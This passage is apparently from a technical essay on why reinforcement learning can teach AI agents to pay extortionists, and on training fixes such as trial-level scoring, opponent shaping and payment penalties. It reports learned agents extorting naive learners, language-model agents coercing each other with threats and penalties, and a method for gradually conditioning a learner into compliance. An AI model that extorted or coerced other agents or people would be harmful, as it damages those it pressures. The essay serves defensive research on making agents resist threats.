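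4. **How quickly does news travel?** Leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group exposed several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret, so a target can't rely on hiding a payment. Extortionists could share transcripts of an AI agent's replies within minutes. But those transcripts may be out of date after the developer updates the model, and a reputation for paying could outlast the behaviour that earned it.

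5. **Do they want anything besides the payment?** Terrorists often want publicity. A manufacturer's competitor might profit from an outage, and a prankster might enjoy making an agent misbehave. Such people belong in the fixed part of the threat rate.

6. **Whom would they threaten instead?** When the agent refuses, an extortionist may turn to another company, as the Argentine guerrillas did, or write to one of the manufacturer's own employees. The manufacturer gains nothing from the second kind of move if the employee pays.

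Rough answers to these questions are enough for a first estimate. Suppose the purchasing agent would receive 100 threats a year if it always paid, at a total cost of $100,000. Suppose also that its developer believes 50 of these would come from people who check a target's record and don't threaten those who refuse. Another 45 would come from mass mailings, and 5 from people with a grudge who would threaten the agent whatever its policy and always follow through. Refusal would prevent only half the threats, and if the other 50 all led to the $10,000 attack, the manufacturer would lose $500,000.

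But people who send mass mailings may seldom carry out their threats. The five people with a grudge would cause $50,000 of damage, so refusing costs less if the mass mailers carry out fewer than one in nine of their threats. The developer could estimate that proportion from what happened to companies that ignored similar messages.

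## What per-episode reward teaches a threatened agent

Suppose the developer decides from these estimates that the purchasing agent should refuse. Ordinary reinforcement learning may still teach it to pay, because training can compare paying with refusing only in episodes where the agent has already received a threat.

### Two effects of paying more often

The earlier model shows how much this leaves out. With a demand of 10 points, a harm of 15 and extortionists who adapt, the agent's expected reward per episode is

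$$J(q) = -(0.1 + 0.8q)(15 - 5q).$$

The first bracket is the threat rate, and the second is the average loss once a threat has arrived. Raising the payment probability $q$ increases the first and reduces the second, so the derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{dJ}{dq} = \underbrace{(0.5 + 4q)}_{\text{cheaper threats}} + \underbrace{(-12 + 4q)}_{\text{more threats}}.$$

The part labelled "cheaper threats" is the per-episode term, which equals the threat rate multiplied by the 5 points the agent saves by paying instead of refusing. It is always positive, so it pushes the agent towards paying. The other part comes from the change in the threat rate. It is always negative and outweighs the per-episode term at every value of $q$.

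| Payment probability | Per-episode term | Threat-rate term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | −12 | −11.5 |
| 0.5 | +2.5 | −10 | −7.5 |
| 1 | +4.5 | −8 | −3.5 |

An agent that followed the sum would learn to refuse from any starting point. Following only the per-episode term teaches it to give in instead. The pressure to give in grows as the agent learns, because the more often it gives in, the more threats it receives to learn from.

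Suppose an agent pays half the time when threatened, receives threats in half of its episodes and loses 6.25 points per episode on average. An update raises its payment probability to 0.6. This looks like an improvement on the episodes already collected, because the agent would have lost only 6 points per episode to the same threats. But the extortionists adapt, the threat rate rises to 58%, and the agent loses 6.96. The next update, to 0.7, also looks like a small improvement, but the loss rises to 7.59. A developer watching this run would see average reward fall even though every update favoured the action that had scored better.

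The same split works for any demand $D$ and expected harm $H$. With $t'(q)$ for how steeply the threat rate rises as $q$ rises,

$$\frac{dJ}{dq} = t(q)(H - D) - t'(q)\,[Dq + H(1-q)].$$

The sign of the per-episode term depends only on whether the expected harm from refusing exceeds the demand. Per-episode training therefore pushes the purchasing agent towards paying whenever more than one refusal in ten leads to the $10,000 attack, even if a policy of refusing would prevent 99 threats in 100.

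### Why the update omits the threat rate

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which estimate how a small change in the network's weights would change expected reward. The calculation starts from the probability of a whole episode. If the agent receives a threat and pays, the episode's probability is the probability of the threat multiplied by the probability of paying. The logarithm of this product is a sum of two terms, one for the environment and one for the policy.

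The standard derivation then drops the environment's terms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the environment strongly affects which episodes occur, but its transition probabilities do not contain the policy's weights, so those terms vanish on differentiation. The proof in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also relies on rewards and transitions not depending on the weights. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states as an assumption that only the policy depends on the weights.

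This assumption makes the method practical because it lets the agent learn without a model of the world. The agent can still learn a good deal of foresight. If refusing a threat at nine o'clock prevents another at noon in the same episode, the learner can credit the refusal, since whether the noon threat arrives depends on the earlier action. But the assumption fails when an extortionist has studied the agent's policy before sending a threat.

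In the model, paying gives a reward of −10 and refusing gives −15. When $q$ rises slightly, payments become more common by exactly as much as refusals become less common, so each threatened episode contributes −10 − (−15) = 5 to the expected update. Multiplying by the threat rate gives $0.5 + 4q$, so the expected update contains only the per-episode term.

To recover the rest, the calculation would have to penalize each threatened episode, because a higher $q$ makes such episodes more common. At $q = 0.5$ that penalty would average 20 points per threatened episode, four times the saving from paying. The learner cannot estimate the penalty from one batch of episodes, because a single policy produced them all and they do not show how many threats a slightly different policy would have received. Some training methods get that information by varying the policy or by modelling the extortionist's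 response.

Threat-free episodes don't teach the agent to refuse either. They score 0, well above the average, so training reinforces whatever the agent did in them. But with no threat to respond to, the agent only bought parts, so training makes it slightly more likely to keep buying parts in the same way.

### Sixteen attempts at one threat

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular policy-gradient method for language models. The developer gives the model the same prompt many times, scores each attempt and subtracts the group's average score to get that attempt's advantage. The update makes the model more likely to repeat attempts with positive advantages.

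Suppose the prompt contains a threat and the model makes 16 attempts, paying in 8 and refusing in 8. Each payment scores −10 and each refusal scores −15, so the average is −12.5. Each payment therefore gets an advantage of +2.5 and each refusal gets −2.5, so the update makes payment more likely. (Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which would turn these advantages into +1 and −1.)

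All 16 attempts begin with the threat already in the prompt, so the group contains no attempt in which the extortionist made no threat. Adding thousands of threat-free prompts would not change this, because the method compares each attempt only with others at the same prompt.

Starting with a model that nearly always refuses slows this process but doesn't reverse it. If all 16 attempts refuse, they all score −15, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group, even if its record of refusing prevented threats in hundreds of other episodes. If 15 refuse and one pays, the payment has an advantage of about +4.7 and each refusal about −0.3. A model that pays once in a thousand attempts would pay at least once in roughly 16 of every 1,000 groups, and each of those groups would push it towards paying.

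A developer can predict the direction of training by comparing the average scores after payments and after refusals at the same threatening prompts. The result depends on how much the agent loses in the simulation when it refuses. Suppose the developer puts threatening emails in the purchasing agent's simulated inbox but never programs the attacks. Paying then costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so the agent learns to refuse because threats are empty. It might then also refuse to pay an overdue bill when a supplier honestly warns that deliveries will otherwise stop, and it might start giving in to threats once further training included real losses after refusals.

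### Policies on which a learner can settle

Other kinds of reinforcement learning have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which estimate the reward that each action leads to in each situation. They usually take the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes try others to improve their estimates.

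In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next situation and the reward depend on the current situation and the agent's action. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which both the next situation and the reward can also depend directly on the agent's policy. Their motivating example is a self-driving car so cautious that other drivers learn to cut it off. Extortion by someone who has studied the target also fits the definition.

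Their main theorem covers learners that eventually choose the action they estimate to be best almost always, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy settles. If such a learner settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable in the situations the learner keeps encountering. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent is following the policy and others are responding to it. If some other action did better while the agent followed its policy, the agent would eventually notice and switch, so its policy would not have settled.

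Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows why this can be bad for the agent. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds 5 points. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who knows its policy either puts 10 points in the closed box or leaves it empty. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability $p$, the predictor puts the points in with probability $p$.

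The closed box is worth $10p$ on average, and both boxes together are worth $10p + 5$. Taking both brings 5 points more whatever the policy, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. It earns 5 points, because the predictor leaves the closed box empty, while always taking only the closed box would earn 10. A policy's expected reward is $5 + 5p$, which rises with $p$. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 gains 10 points from the more favorable prediction and loses 5 from leaving the open box behind, but the learner responds only to the loss.

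Threats have the same structure. Once the target in the model has received a threat, it loses 10 points if it pays and 15 if it refuses, whatever its policy. Always paying is therefore the only ratifiable response. Because 10% of extortionists threaten the target however it behaves, it keeps receiving threats and the theorem applies. If it settles, it settles on always paying and loses 9 points per episode, compared with the 1.5 it would lose by always refusing.

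Ratifiability doesn't always favour paying, because extortionists may bluff more often against targets known to pay. Suppose they would carry out every refused threat against a target that never pays, a third of refused threats against one that always pays, and proportions in between for mixed policies. An agent that refuses a threat then loses 15 points on average if it is known never to pay, and 5 if it is known always to pay. The only ratifiable policy is to pay half the time, when paying and refusing each lose 10 points per threat on average. That policy loses an average of 5 points per episode, still far more than always refusing.

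Some learners can't settle there. Bell and colleagues discuss Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which a traveller must choose between two cities. Death has predicted the traveller's policy and waits in the city the traveller is more likely to choose. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, but a learner that almost always takes its highest-rated action can't mix evenly, so it never settles. In the researchers' simulations of a similar problem, learners that randomised more smoothly did settle if they reduced the randomness slowly. If a developer's agent keeps switching between paying and refusing, the cause may be the bluffing pattern rather than a programming error.

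The theorem does not cover policy-gradient methods, which Bell and colleagues left for later work. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result for environments that change in response to the deployed policy. They analysed repeated retraining and gradient steps on a modified reward objective. Under certain assumptions about how the environment responds, both procedures converge to a "performatively stable" policy, which is the best policy for the environment it produces. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such a policy can be worse than the best one overall, and that most work on reinforcement learning ignores the deployed policy's effect on its environment.

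Suppose a developer deploys an agent that pays half the time, then retrains it on the threats recorded during deployment. Half of the recorded episodes contain a threat, so always paying would lower the loss from 6.25 points to 5 if threats stayed that frequent. But once the developer deploys a version that always pays, the threat rate rises to 90% and the loss to 9. Retraining on the new records again produces an agent that always pays. This policy is performatively stable, so more rounds of the same procedure won't improve it.

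### When the threats stop

The theorem applies only to situations that the agent keeps encountering, so an agent can go on refusing if it isn't repeatedly threatened. The single calculating extortionist makes threats only if the chance of payment exceeds one-third. He never threatens an agent that starts out paying one time in five, so that agent doesn't learn to pay, and its tendency to refuse can last indefinitely. An agent that starts out paying half the time receives threats, learns to pay and goes on receiving them. The two agents could use the same algorithm and reward, and differ only in their initial chance of paying.

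This protection depends on nobody else making threats. Suppose a prankster who doesn't care about payment threatens the refusing agent in one episode out of a hundred and always follows through. Each of those episodes teaches the agent that paying loses less than refusing. Its payment probability slowly rises, and when it passes one-third, the calculating extortionist starts making threats again. A learner's occasional experimental payments can also attract threats. An extortionist with costs as low as those in the CL0P example, who needs fewer than one victim in a hundred to pay, would profit from threatening an agent that pays only 1% of the time.

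An agent could keep refusing even frequent threats if it never tried paying. Bell and colleagues prove a weaker version of their theorem for learners whose estimates are accurate only for actions they keep taking. Such a learner can settle on any policy that always takes the same action, including always refusing, because it never finds out that paying earns more reward. But language models sample their responses at random, so a model that gives paying some probability will sometimes pay.

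If a developer's model already refuses to give in to threats, leaving threats out of reinforcement learning may therefore be safer than including them with per-episode reward. Training on other tasks, such as negotiations in which concessions are rewarded, could still weaken refusal, because the same weights govern all of the model's behaviour.

### Extortion without an announcement

An extortionist can also exploit a learner without threatening it. Christiano describes "implicit extortion", in which the manipulator never mentions consequences but causes harm whenever the target fails to do what he wants. Over time, the target learns that failing to comply is followed by bad results, and it complies.

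In his example, a manipulator asks an agent for $100 every day and attacks it on days when it doesn't pay. An attack costs the manipulator $500 and the agent $150. The agent has learned to pay but tries something else 10% of the time, so out of ten requests it pays nine and refuses one. The manipulator collects $900, spends $500 on a single attack and keeps $400. The agent loses $1,050 in all, but on any given day paying costs it $50 less than refusing.

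The manipulator's costs depend on how often the agent refuses. By the break-even formula from the discussion of ransomware, he profits only if the agent pays more than five times in six. If it pays only half the time, he loses $2,000 over ten requests. Early training is therefore expensive for him, but Christiano suggests a way around this. The manipulator could begin by sending back $20 whenever the agent sends $10, then gradually reduce the amount he returns and introduce the attacks as payment becomes a habit. The agent responds to the difference between the results of paying and not paying, and a reward for paying can create the same difference as a punishment for refusing.

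A policy of refusing threats offers little protection here, because the agent never receives a threat. For example, a company might face a hidden smear campaign every time it changes its product. From its sales and reviews, it might be unable to tell the campaign's effects from those of customers disliking the changes. Learning from feedback is normally the right response to unhappy customers, so the company can't simply stop doing so. Christiano argues that the same weakness affects agents that plan with a learned model of the world, since the model would accurately predict that not paying leads to harm.

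He also explains why experience doesn't teach the agent to refuse. Complying hurts the agent because other manipulators notice and make their own demands, but this happens slowly, after the agent has already updated its policy many times. He considers it basically impossible for a reinforcement learning algorithm to trace the later demands back to the earlier compliance. This is correct for per-episode reward but too strong for training that scores a long series of episodes as one unit, although the link between complying and a demand months later would still be faint.

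In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996), Brafman and Tennenholtz studied how a designer could use the agents he controls to influence other people's agents, including reinforcement learners. They wanted to encourage good behaviour, such as robots returning tools to a shared warehouse, and identified punishment and reward as the main ways to do it. An extortionist could use the same methods for his own benefit.

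More recent experiments show that software can discover the technique by itself. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) pairs two kinds of agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The first agent, a naive learner, updates towards higher reward while treating the other player as a fixed part of its environment. The second trains on its total reward over the whole course of the naive learner's training. The second agent learns to extort the naive learner by rewarding its cooperation just enough that it keeps cooperating on unfair terms.

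A model with frozen weights can be vulnerable too. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained an agent to adapt to its opponent within an episode, then froze its weights. A new agent trained only against the frozen one learned to exploit its adaptability and push it into unfair cooperation. Neither experiment involved announced threats, and small games are much simpler than a company's inbox. But a deployed purchasing agent that keeps notes on the results of past decisions would also adapt with frozen weights, and someone could shape those notes by punishing refusals.

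### Training a language model against its own copies

One experiment on a large language model tests part of this theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, describes training Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to play against copies of itself. The aim was to find out whether rewarding one kind of choice in training would also change the model's views about rational choice in general.

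In the basic game, the two copies each get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Some versions raised the reward for defecting alone to 10. The 32 prompts presented the game in different ways, for example as two market stalls choosing whether to hold or slash their prices. At each training step, the model made a group of 16 attempts at each prompt. Each attempt's grade was the average score its choice would earn against the other attempts in its group, and this grade was then compared with the group's average.

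Suppose nine attempts in ten cooperate. In a large group, a cooperating attempt averages 0.8 points against the others and a defecting attempt averages 1.8, while the group average is 0.9. The update therefore favours defection. A group in which everyone cooperates would average 1 point and one in which everyone defects would average 0, but the method never compares groups, so this difference doesn't affect the update. Training converged after 70 steps, with the model defecting more and earning less on average than at the start.

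A reader objected that a falling average means the training has gone badly wrong. The reply was that standard algorithms improve a policy against opponents they treat as fixed, and that the trained model would outscore the original against the same opponent. Both points apply to threats. The algorithm worked as designed, but a developer who wanted a high average would still be disappointed.

The training also changed how the model talked about decision theory. When asked for its favourite theory 1,000 times, it named causal decision theory (CDT) 3.4 times as often as before. On 24 of the 130 questions in a benchmark of decision-theoretic attitudes, its answer moved from one that only evidential decision theory supports to one that only CDT supports, and 2 answers moved the other way. When asked 20 times whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin in this game, the model never said yes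 before training and said yes 18 times afterwards.

The researchers deliberately kept the games and the grading method simple to make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that a company would train a production model directly on such games. The pressure towards causal decision theory may be much weaker in realistic work with several agents, and other training might easily override it. They don't know how large the effect would be in practice.

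Evidence from other models suggests that the effect has not been large so far. When asked the same question, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory (FDT) in all 100 attempts. One of the benchmark's developers took results like these as a sign that AI companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant kind of training. Another reader suspected that models name FDT because they expect people who ask about decision theory to like it, in which case the answers would be weak evidence of how the models act.

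Defecting in these games doesn't by itself show that the model adopted CDT, because other decision theories may also recommend it. A commenter who generally prefers FDT thought that FDT would probably recommend defecting too. The paper makes a similar point about evidential decision theory (EDT). An agent that knows exactly how likely it is to cooperate learns nothing about its twin from its own choice, so EDT would recommend defecting. The model's stated preference may have shifted because texts about the prisoner's dilemma often associate defection with CDT.

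Comments on Redwood Research's blog describe an exception to this result. If the two copies shared their random numbers as well as their weights, they would always make the same choice. Cooperating attempts would score 1 and defecting attempts would score 0, so training would favour cooperation. Ordinary training favours defection because each attempt draws its own random numbers, so one attempt can defect while the others cooperate. Similarly, one attempt can pay an extortionist without making the other attempts in its group more likely to face a threat.

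### What remains untested for threats

A model that moved towards CDT might become readier to pay blackmailers, as followers of CDT do in Mechanical Blackmail, but the Kimi experiment included no threats and so did not test this. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on threats with per-episode reward and measured whether it learned to pay. The prediction that language models would learn to pay is based on the derivation, the theorems and experiments with other games.

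In the nearest work on threats, Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on written examples of how to respond, without a reward signal. In their preliminary tests, some language models seemed inclined never to give in, and the researchers had to rewrite the prompt to get more varied behaviour. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on something the target had no reason to care about. Both findings matter for training on threats, since a model that never gives in leaves the algorithm nothing to reinforce, and a model that gives in to pointless threats may not be weighing harms against demands at all.

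*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) examines coercion between language-model agents, apparently without training them for it. One agent tries to get another's approval, sometimes by threatening it or by penalizing it to show that it can. The coercing agents imposed such penalties in 65% of the coercion transcripts and made conditional threats in 54%. When targets approved, none of the 71 sentences that mentioned the threats or their consequences gave them as a reason for approving. A target's explanation to the agent coercing it may not reflect what changed its answer, so approval rates with and without threats are better evidence of the threats' effect.

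A small experiment could test the prediction. The developer would train two copies of a model that pays about half the time, using the same demands and harms as in the threat model. One copy would face threats in half of its episodes throughout training. The other would face simulated extortionists who, after every update, adjusted how often they made threats to how often it now paid. Both copies should learn to pay, but the first copy's average loss should fall from 6.25 points towards 5, while the second's should rise towards 9.

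## Crediting a refusal with the threats it prevents later

To credit a refusal with the threats it prevents, a developer can score the refusal together with later episodes. The developer can also estimate how extortionists will respond and build that estimate into the training update or the reward.

### Scoring several episodes as one trial

A trial is a series of episodes that the developer scores as one unit. It has to be long enough for extortionists to notice that the agent refuses. Suppose the agent in the threat model has always paid, so it receives threats in 90% of episodes. It then starts refusing every threat, and after each episode the threat rate falls halfway from its current level to 10%.

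| Episode | Threat rate under refusal | Loss in this episode | Total loss from refusing | Total loss from paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 21 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 25.5 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3 | 28.5 | 36 |

Refusing scores worse in trials of one or two episodes and better from the third onwards.

Three episodes may still be too few to change an agent that pays, because such an agent only occasionally tries refusing. Suppose it refuses one threat, which scores 5 points less than paying, and pays all the others. The threat rate drops from 90% to 50% in the next episode, then recovers to 70% and 80% as the payments resume. The refusal therefore prevents an average of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 threats in those episodes, and each prevented threat saves 10 points. In a three-episode trial, refusing in the first episode gains 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 point, refusing in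 the second loses 1 point, and refusing in the third loses 5. If the agent can't tell which episode it is in, training favours paying overall. With these numbers, a trial needs six episodes before training favours refusal.

Keeping an agent refusing is easier than teaching it to refuse. Four-episode trials are enough, because each occasional payment attracts further threats, each of which takes 15 points from the agent.

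An agent that knows its place in the trial can learn to refuse early and give in at the end. Giving in during the last episode brings no later threats that would lower the agent's reward, so Selten's backward reasoning applies. Ending trials at random keeps the agent from knowing which episode is the last.

Longer trials also add noise, since each refusal gets credit or blame for everything else that happens in the trial. But the advantage of refusing can grow faster than the noise, so the shortest trial that favours refusal is a poor choice. Suppose luck in purchasing gives each episode's reward a standard deviation of 20 points. Over three episodes, refusing beats paying by only 1.5 points, while the total reward has a standard deviation of about 35. The developer would need roughly 4,300 trials of each policy for the difference to reach two standard errors. Over ten episodes, refusing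 beats paying by 51 points, the standard deviation is about 63, and 13 trials of each policy would be enough.

With GRPO, the developer would compare 16 whole trials from the same starting point instead of 16 replies to the same threat. The simulated extortionists also have to react to what the agent did earlier in the trial. If they react to its weights instead, all 16 trials face extortionists with the same expectations, and the ordinary update doesn't account for this reaction, however long the trials are. Scoring whole trials can therefore teach an agent the value of a reputation, but not the effect of being predictable from its weights.

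### Anticipating the extortionist's next update

Opponent shaping means training an agent to account for how its behaviour changes what other learners learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues proposed an early method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Unlike a naive learner, a LOLA agent changes its policy to increase the reward it would get after the other player's next learning update.

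Write $V_1$ and $V_2$ for the two players' expected rewards, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the parameters of their policies, and $\eta$ for the size of the other player's learning step. The LOLA agent changes its parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2.$$

A naive learner would use only the first term. The added term measures how the agent's parameters alter the other player's next step and how much that step matters to the agent.

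In the threat model, let a single calculating extortionist make threats with probability $t$ and adjust $t$ by trial and error. His expected profit is $t(15q-5)$, and the target's expected reward is $-t(15-5q)$. The direction for $q$ becomes

$$5t - 15\eta\,(15-5q).$$

The $5t$ term is the familiar gain from paying instead of refusing, and the rest is the loss from encouraging the extortionist. For a target that always pays and receives threats 90% of the time, the expression equals $4.5 - 150\eta$, so LOLA pushes the target towards refusal only if $\eta$ is above 0.03. Against an extortionist who learns more slowly than that, a LOLA agent learns to pay.

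To calculate the added term, a developer needs the other player's reward function and policy parameters. The developer has both for a simulated extortionist but would have to infer them for a real one. Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates the other player's policy from its behaviour. Estimates of the second derivatives from sampled episodes are also noisy, which can make training unstable.

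LOLA worked well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Naive learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. LOLA did much worse in the version of Chicken used in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), where two drivers who both go straight lose 100 points each. A LOLA agent usually goes straight because it expects the other driver to learn to swerve, so two LOLA agents playing each other lost an average of about 86 points. A target trained this way could likewise keep refusing an extortionist who has committed himself and won't back down.

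### Testing each policy against the threats it attracts

A developer can also measure the response directly, by deploying slightly different policies and counting the threats each receives. The theory comes from work on predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

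The bank's usual remedy is to retrain on new data. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can settle on a stable model that isn't the best one, as in performative reinforcement learning. It may also never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one-half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so with each retraining the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

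The stable and best models are close together if the data respond weakly to the model and the loss function curves steeply enough. In a reinforcement learning example from Mandal and colleagues, the stable policy always takes one action, and mixing in another a quarter of the time earns at most about 6% more. In the threat model, however, the stable policy is to always pay and the best policy is to always refuse.

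Perdomo and colleagues also show that when people adapt strategically to a model, the best model is the one a player would choose if it committed first and the others then responded. Schelling's target also commits first, by committing to refuse before any threat arrives.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* presents a method for searching for the best policy instead of a stable one. The method shifts the current policy slightly in opposite directions, measures how each version does in the environment it produces, and moves towards the better one. For example, an agent that pays half the time could try paying 40% and 60% of the time. Once extortionists have adapted, it loses 5.46 points per episode at 40% and 6.96 at 60%. The rate of change in reward with respect to the probability of paying is therefore −1.5/0.2 = −7.5, which equals the sum of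 the two effects calculated earlier.

The method needs a lot of data, though it doesn't need a model of the extortionists. If purchasing luck varies as much as before, the developer would need about 1,400 episodes under each version to detect the 1.5-point difference reliably. Shifting the payment probability by one percentage point each way, instead of ten, would require a hundred times as many episodes. In the paper's general analysis, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of policy evaluations required by about 16.

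The guarantee of finding the best policy also depends on a bonus for randomness strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. The bonus keeps every action's probability above a minimum, so the agent would still pay occasionally. That could be enough to attract an extortionist with costs as low as CL0P's.

Extortionists may also take time to adapt to each version. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) suggests keeping a policy in place for several rounds before retraining. The method that converged fastest in the paper's simulations also combines data from those rounds, giving more weight to recent ones. But these methods look for a stable policy, which in the threat model is always paying, so they would help the developer reach that policy in fewer retrainings. Keeping each policy in place for several rounds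 would be more useful in a direct comparison of policies.

### Learning the response from experience

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, treats each episode as one move in a longer game. After every episode, the other player updates its policy and M-FOS chooses the policy its agent will use in the next one. Training rewards M-FOS for its agent's total reward over a trial of many episodes (100 in the simplest games). M-FOS therefore learns how its opponents respond without needing a formula for how they learn.

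In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used to test M-FOS, mutual cooperation scores −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its opponent −2.14. LOLA averaged −1.30 against the same kind of opponent. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating. It then kept switching between extortion and plain defection, faster than the naive learner could adjust.

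According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS can work from the players' policy parameters, or from records of past play if those contain enough information about the policies. A developer would have only the records when dealing with real extortionists.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) simplified M-FOS into a method called SHAPER. It uses a single network whose memory lasts for the whole trial, so the agent can respond both to the current episode and to how the other player has changed since earlier ones. In one test, the other player stopped learning after two episodes. SHAPER responded by exploiting the fixed policy and averaged −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 for a version without memory across episodes.

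In their longest games, only evolutionary training worked. This method makes random changes to the network's weights, scores each variant over whole trials, and moves towards the variants that did well. Unlike an ordinary policy gradient, it can capture how extortionists respond to the weights themselves, because each variant is scored against the threats it attracts. Population-based training, which copies the most successful agents, can also capture this response, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

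These methods also need a lot of experience. For the simplest games, Lu and colleagues used batches of 4,096, or about 400,000 episodes each, although they calculated expected rewards exactly instead of playing the episodes out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* raises the question of how to train this way where mistakes are dangerous. A company could hardly accept thousands of real attacks to teach its purchasing agent to refuse, so most of the training would have to happen in simulation.

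Simulations can also give misleading results. In a game about collecting coins, Khan and colleagues found that experienced agents could succeed by taking every coin before a new opponent had learned to play. A developer should therefore check that the simulated extortionists are still learning, for example by confirming that they threaten an agent more when it starts giving in.

### An experiment with language models

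In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted these methods to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. They trained two agents built on Gemma-2-2b, a small open-weight model from Google, to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got none.

Each episode lasted 20 rounds. In the baseline, both agents updated after every episode to increase their reward for that episode. In the main experiment, one agent still updated this way, while the other updated only after each trial of five episodes, to increase its total reward over all 100 rounds.

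When the researchers scored both agents by episode, both learned to defect and averaged 1 point per round. When they scored one by trial, it averaged 3.96 points and its opponent averaged 0.1. These averages come from 100 games played after training, repeated for five random seeds. During training, the agent scored by trial first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and later slowly cut it further. It did almost equally well whether its opponents started out more cooperative or less, and it also won at chicken and matching pennies.

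The gap between 3.96 and 0.1 is strong evidence that a small language model can learn to exploit effects that reach across episodes. It is weaker evidence that the difference in scoring window alone caused the gap, because the agents also differed in other ways. The agent scored by trial saw a running count of the outcomes in all earlier rounds of the trial, while its opponent saw only the previous round. The agent scored by trial also updated a fifth as often as its opponent and used different training settings.

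Garcia Segura and colleagues ran a partial check with two agents scored per episode. They gave one agent a count of outcomes that reset each episode, and both agents still averaged 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma. A cleaner test would give both agents memory of the whole trial and change only how many episodes contribute to each update.

In this experiment, the far-sighted agent exploited the agent scored by episode. The same kind of training could teach a purchasing agent to refuse threats, or to take advantage of suppliers who adapt to its behaviour. The payoffs and the opponents both affect the result. When the researchers raised the far-sighted agent's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, it led its opponent to cooperate, and averaged 5.88 points to the opponent's 2.86. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* reports that cooperation replaced extortion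 in mixed pools of naive and far-sighted learners.

The Cooperative AI Foundation describes another remedy, training M-FOS on the average reward of all players. Including extortionists in that average would be a mistake, because the agent would learn to pay. In the threat model, a payment moves 10 points from the target to the extortionist and leaves their combined total unchanged, while a refusal followed by an attack lowers that total by 20.

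Training on trials was also less stable. The algorithm has to predict the remaining reward, which ranged from a whole trial's worth at the start to one round's worth at the end. Early prediction errors were large enough to overwhelm the rest of the training signal. Some agents learned to produce illegal moves, apparently because this made their rewards easier to predict. In the main experiments, the researchers addressed this by weighting prediction errors at 0.001 instead of 0.2. A developer who trains a purchasing agent on long trials could check for a similar rise in empty or malformed replies.

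### Charging the agent for future threats

A developer can keep scoring each episode separately and subtract a penalty for the estimated harm from future threats whenever the agent pays an extortionist. Suppose this penalty is 8 points in the threat model. Paying scores −18 and refusing −15. In a GRPO group with 8 payments and 8 refusals, each refusal now has an advantage of +1.5 and each payment −1.5, so the update favours refusal.

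The right penalty for paying depends on what extortionists respond to. If they respond only to payments they hear about, the trial example gives a direct estimate. Paying once instead of refusing leads to 0.8 extra threats over the following episodes. The agent loses 8 points from these threats if it gives in to them and 12 if it refuses.

If extortionists can examine the agent's policy, the charge has to replace the missing threat-rate term, so

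$$C = \frac{t'(q)}{t(q)}\,[Dq + H(1-q)].$$

This comes to about 9 points for an agent that always pays, 20 for one that pays half the time, and 120 for one that almost never pays. The last figure is so high because extortionists respond to what the agent would do if threatened, but an agent that attracts few threats makes few actual payments. Each payment then has to account for the harm from many new threats.

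Any charge above 5 points makes refusing score better than paying in this model, so the developer doesn't need an exact figure. For the purchasing agent, the charge has to exceed $9,000 if attacks always follow refusals. That would be justified if each payment led to more than nine further demands of $1,000 that the agent would also pay. If extortionists don't adapt at all, the correct charge is zero, and a charge large enough to produce refusal makes the agent worse off.

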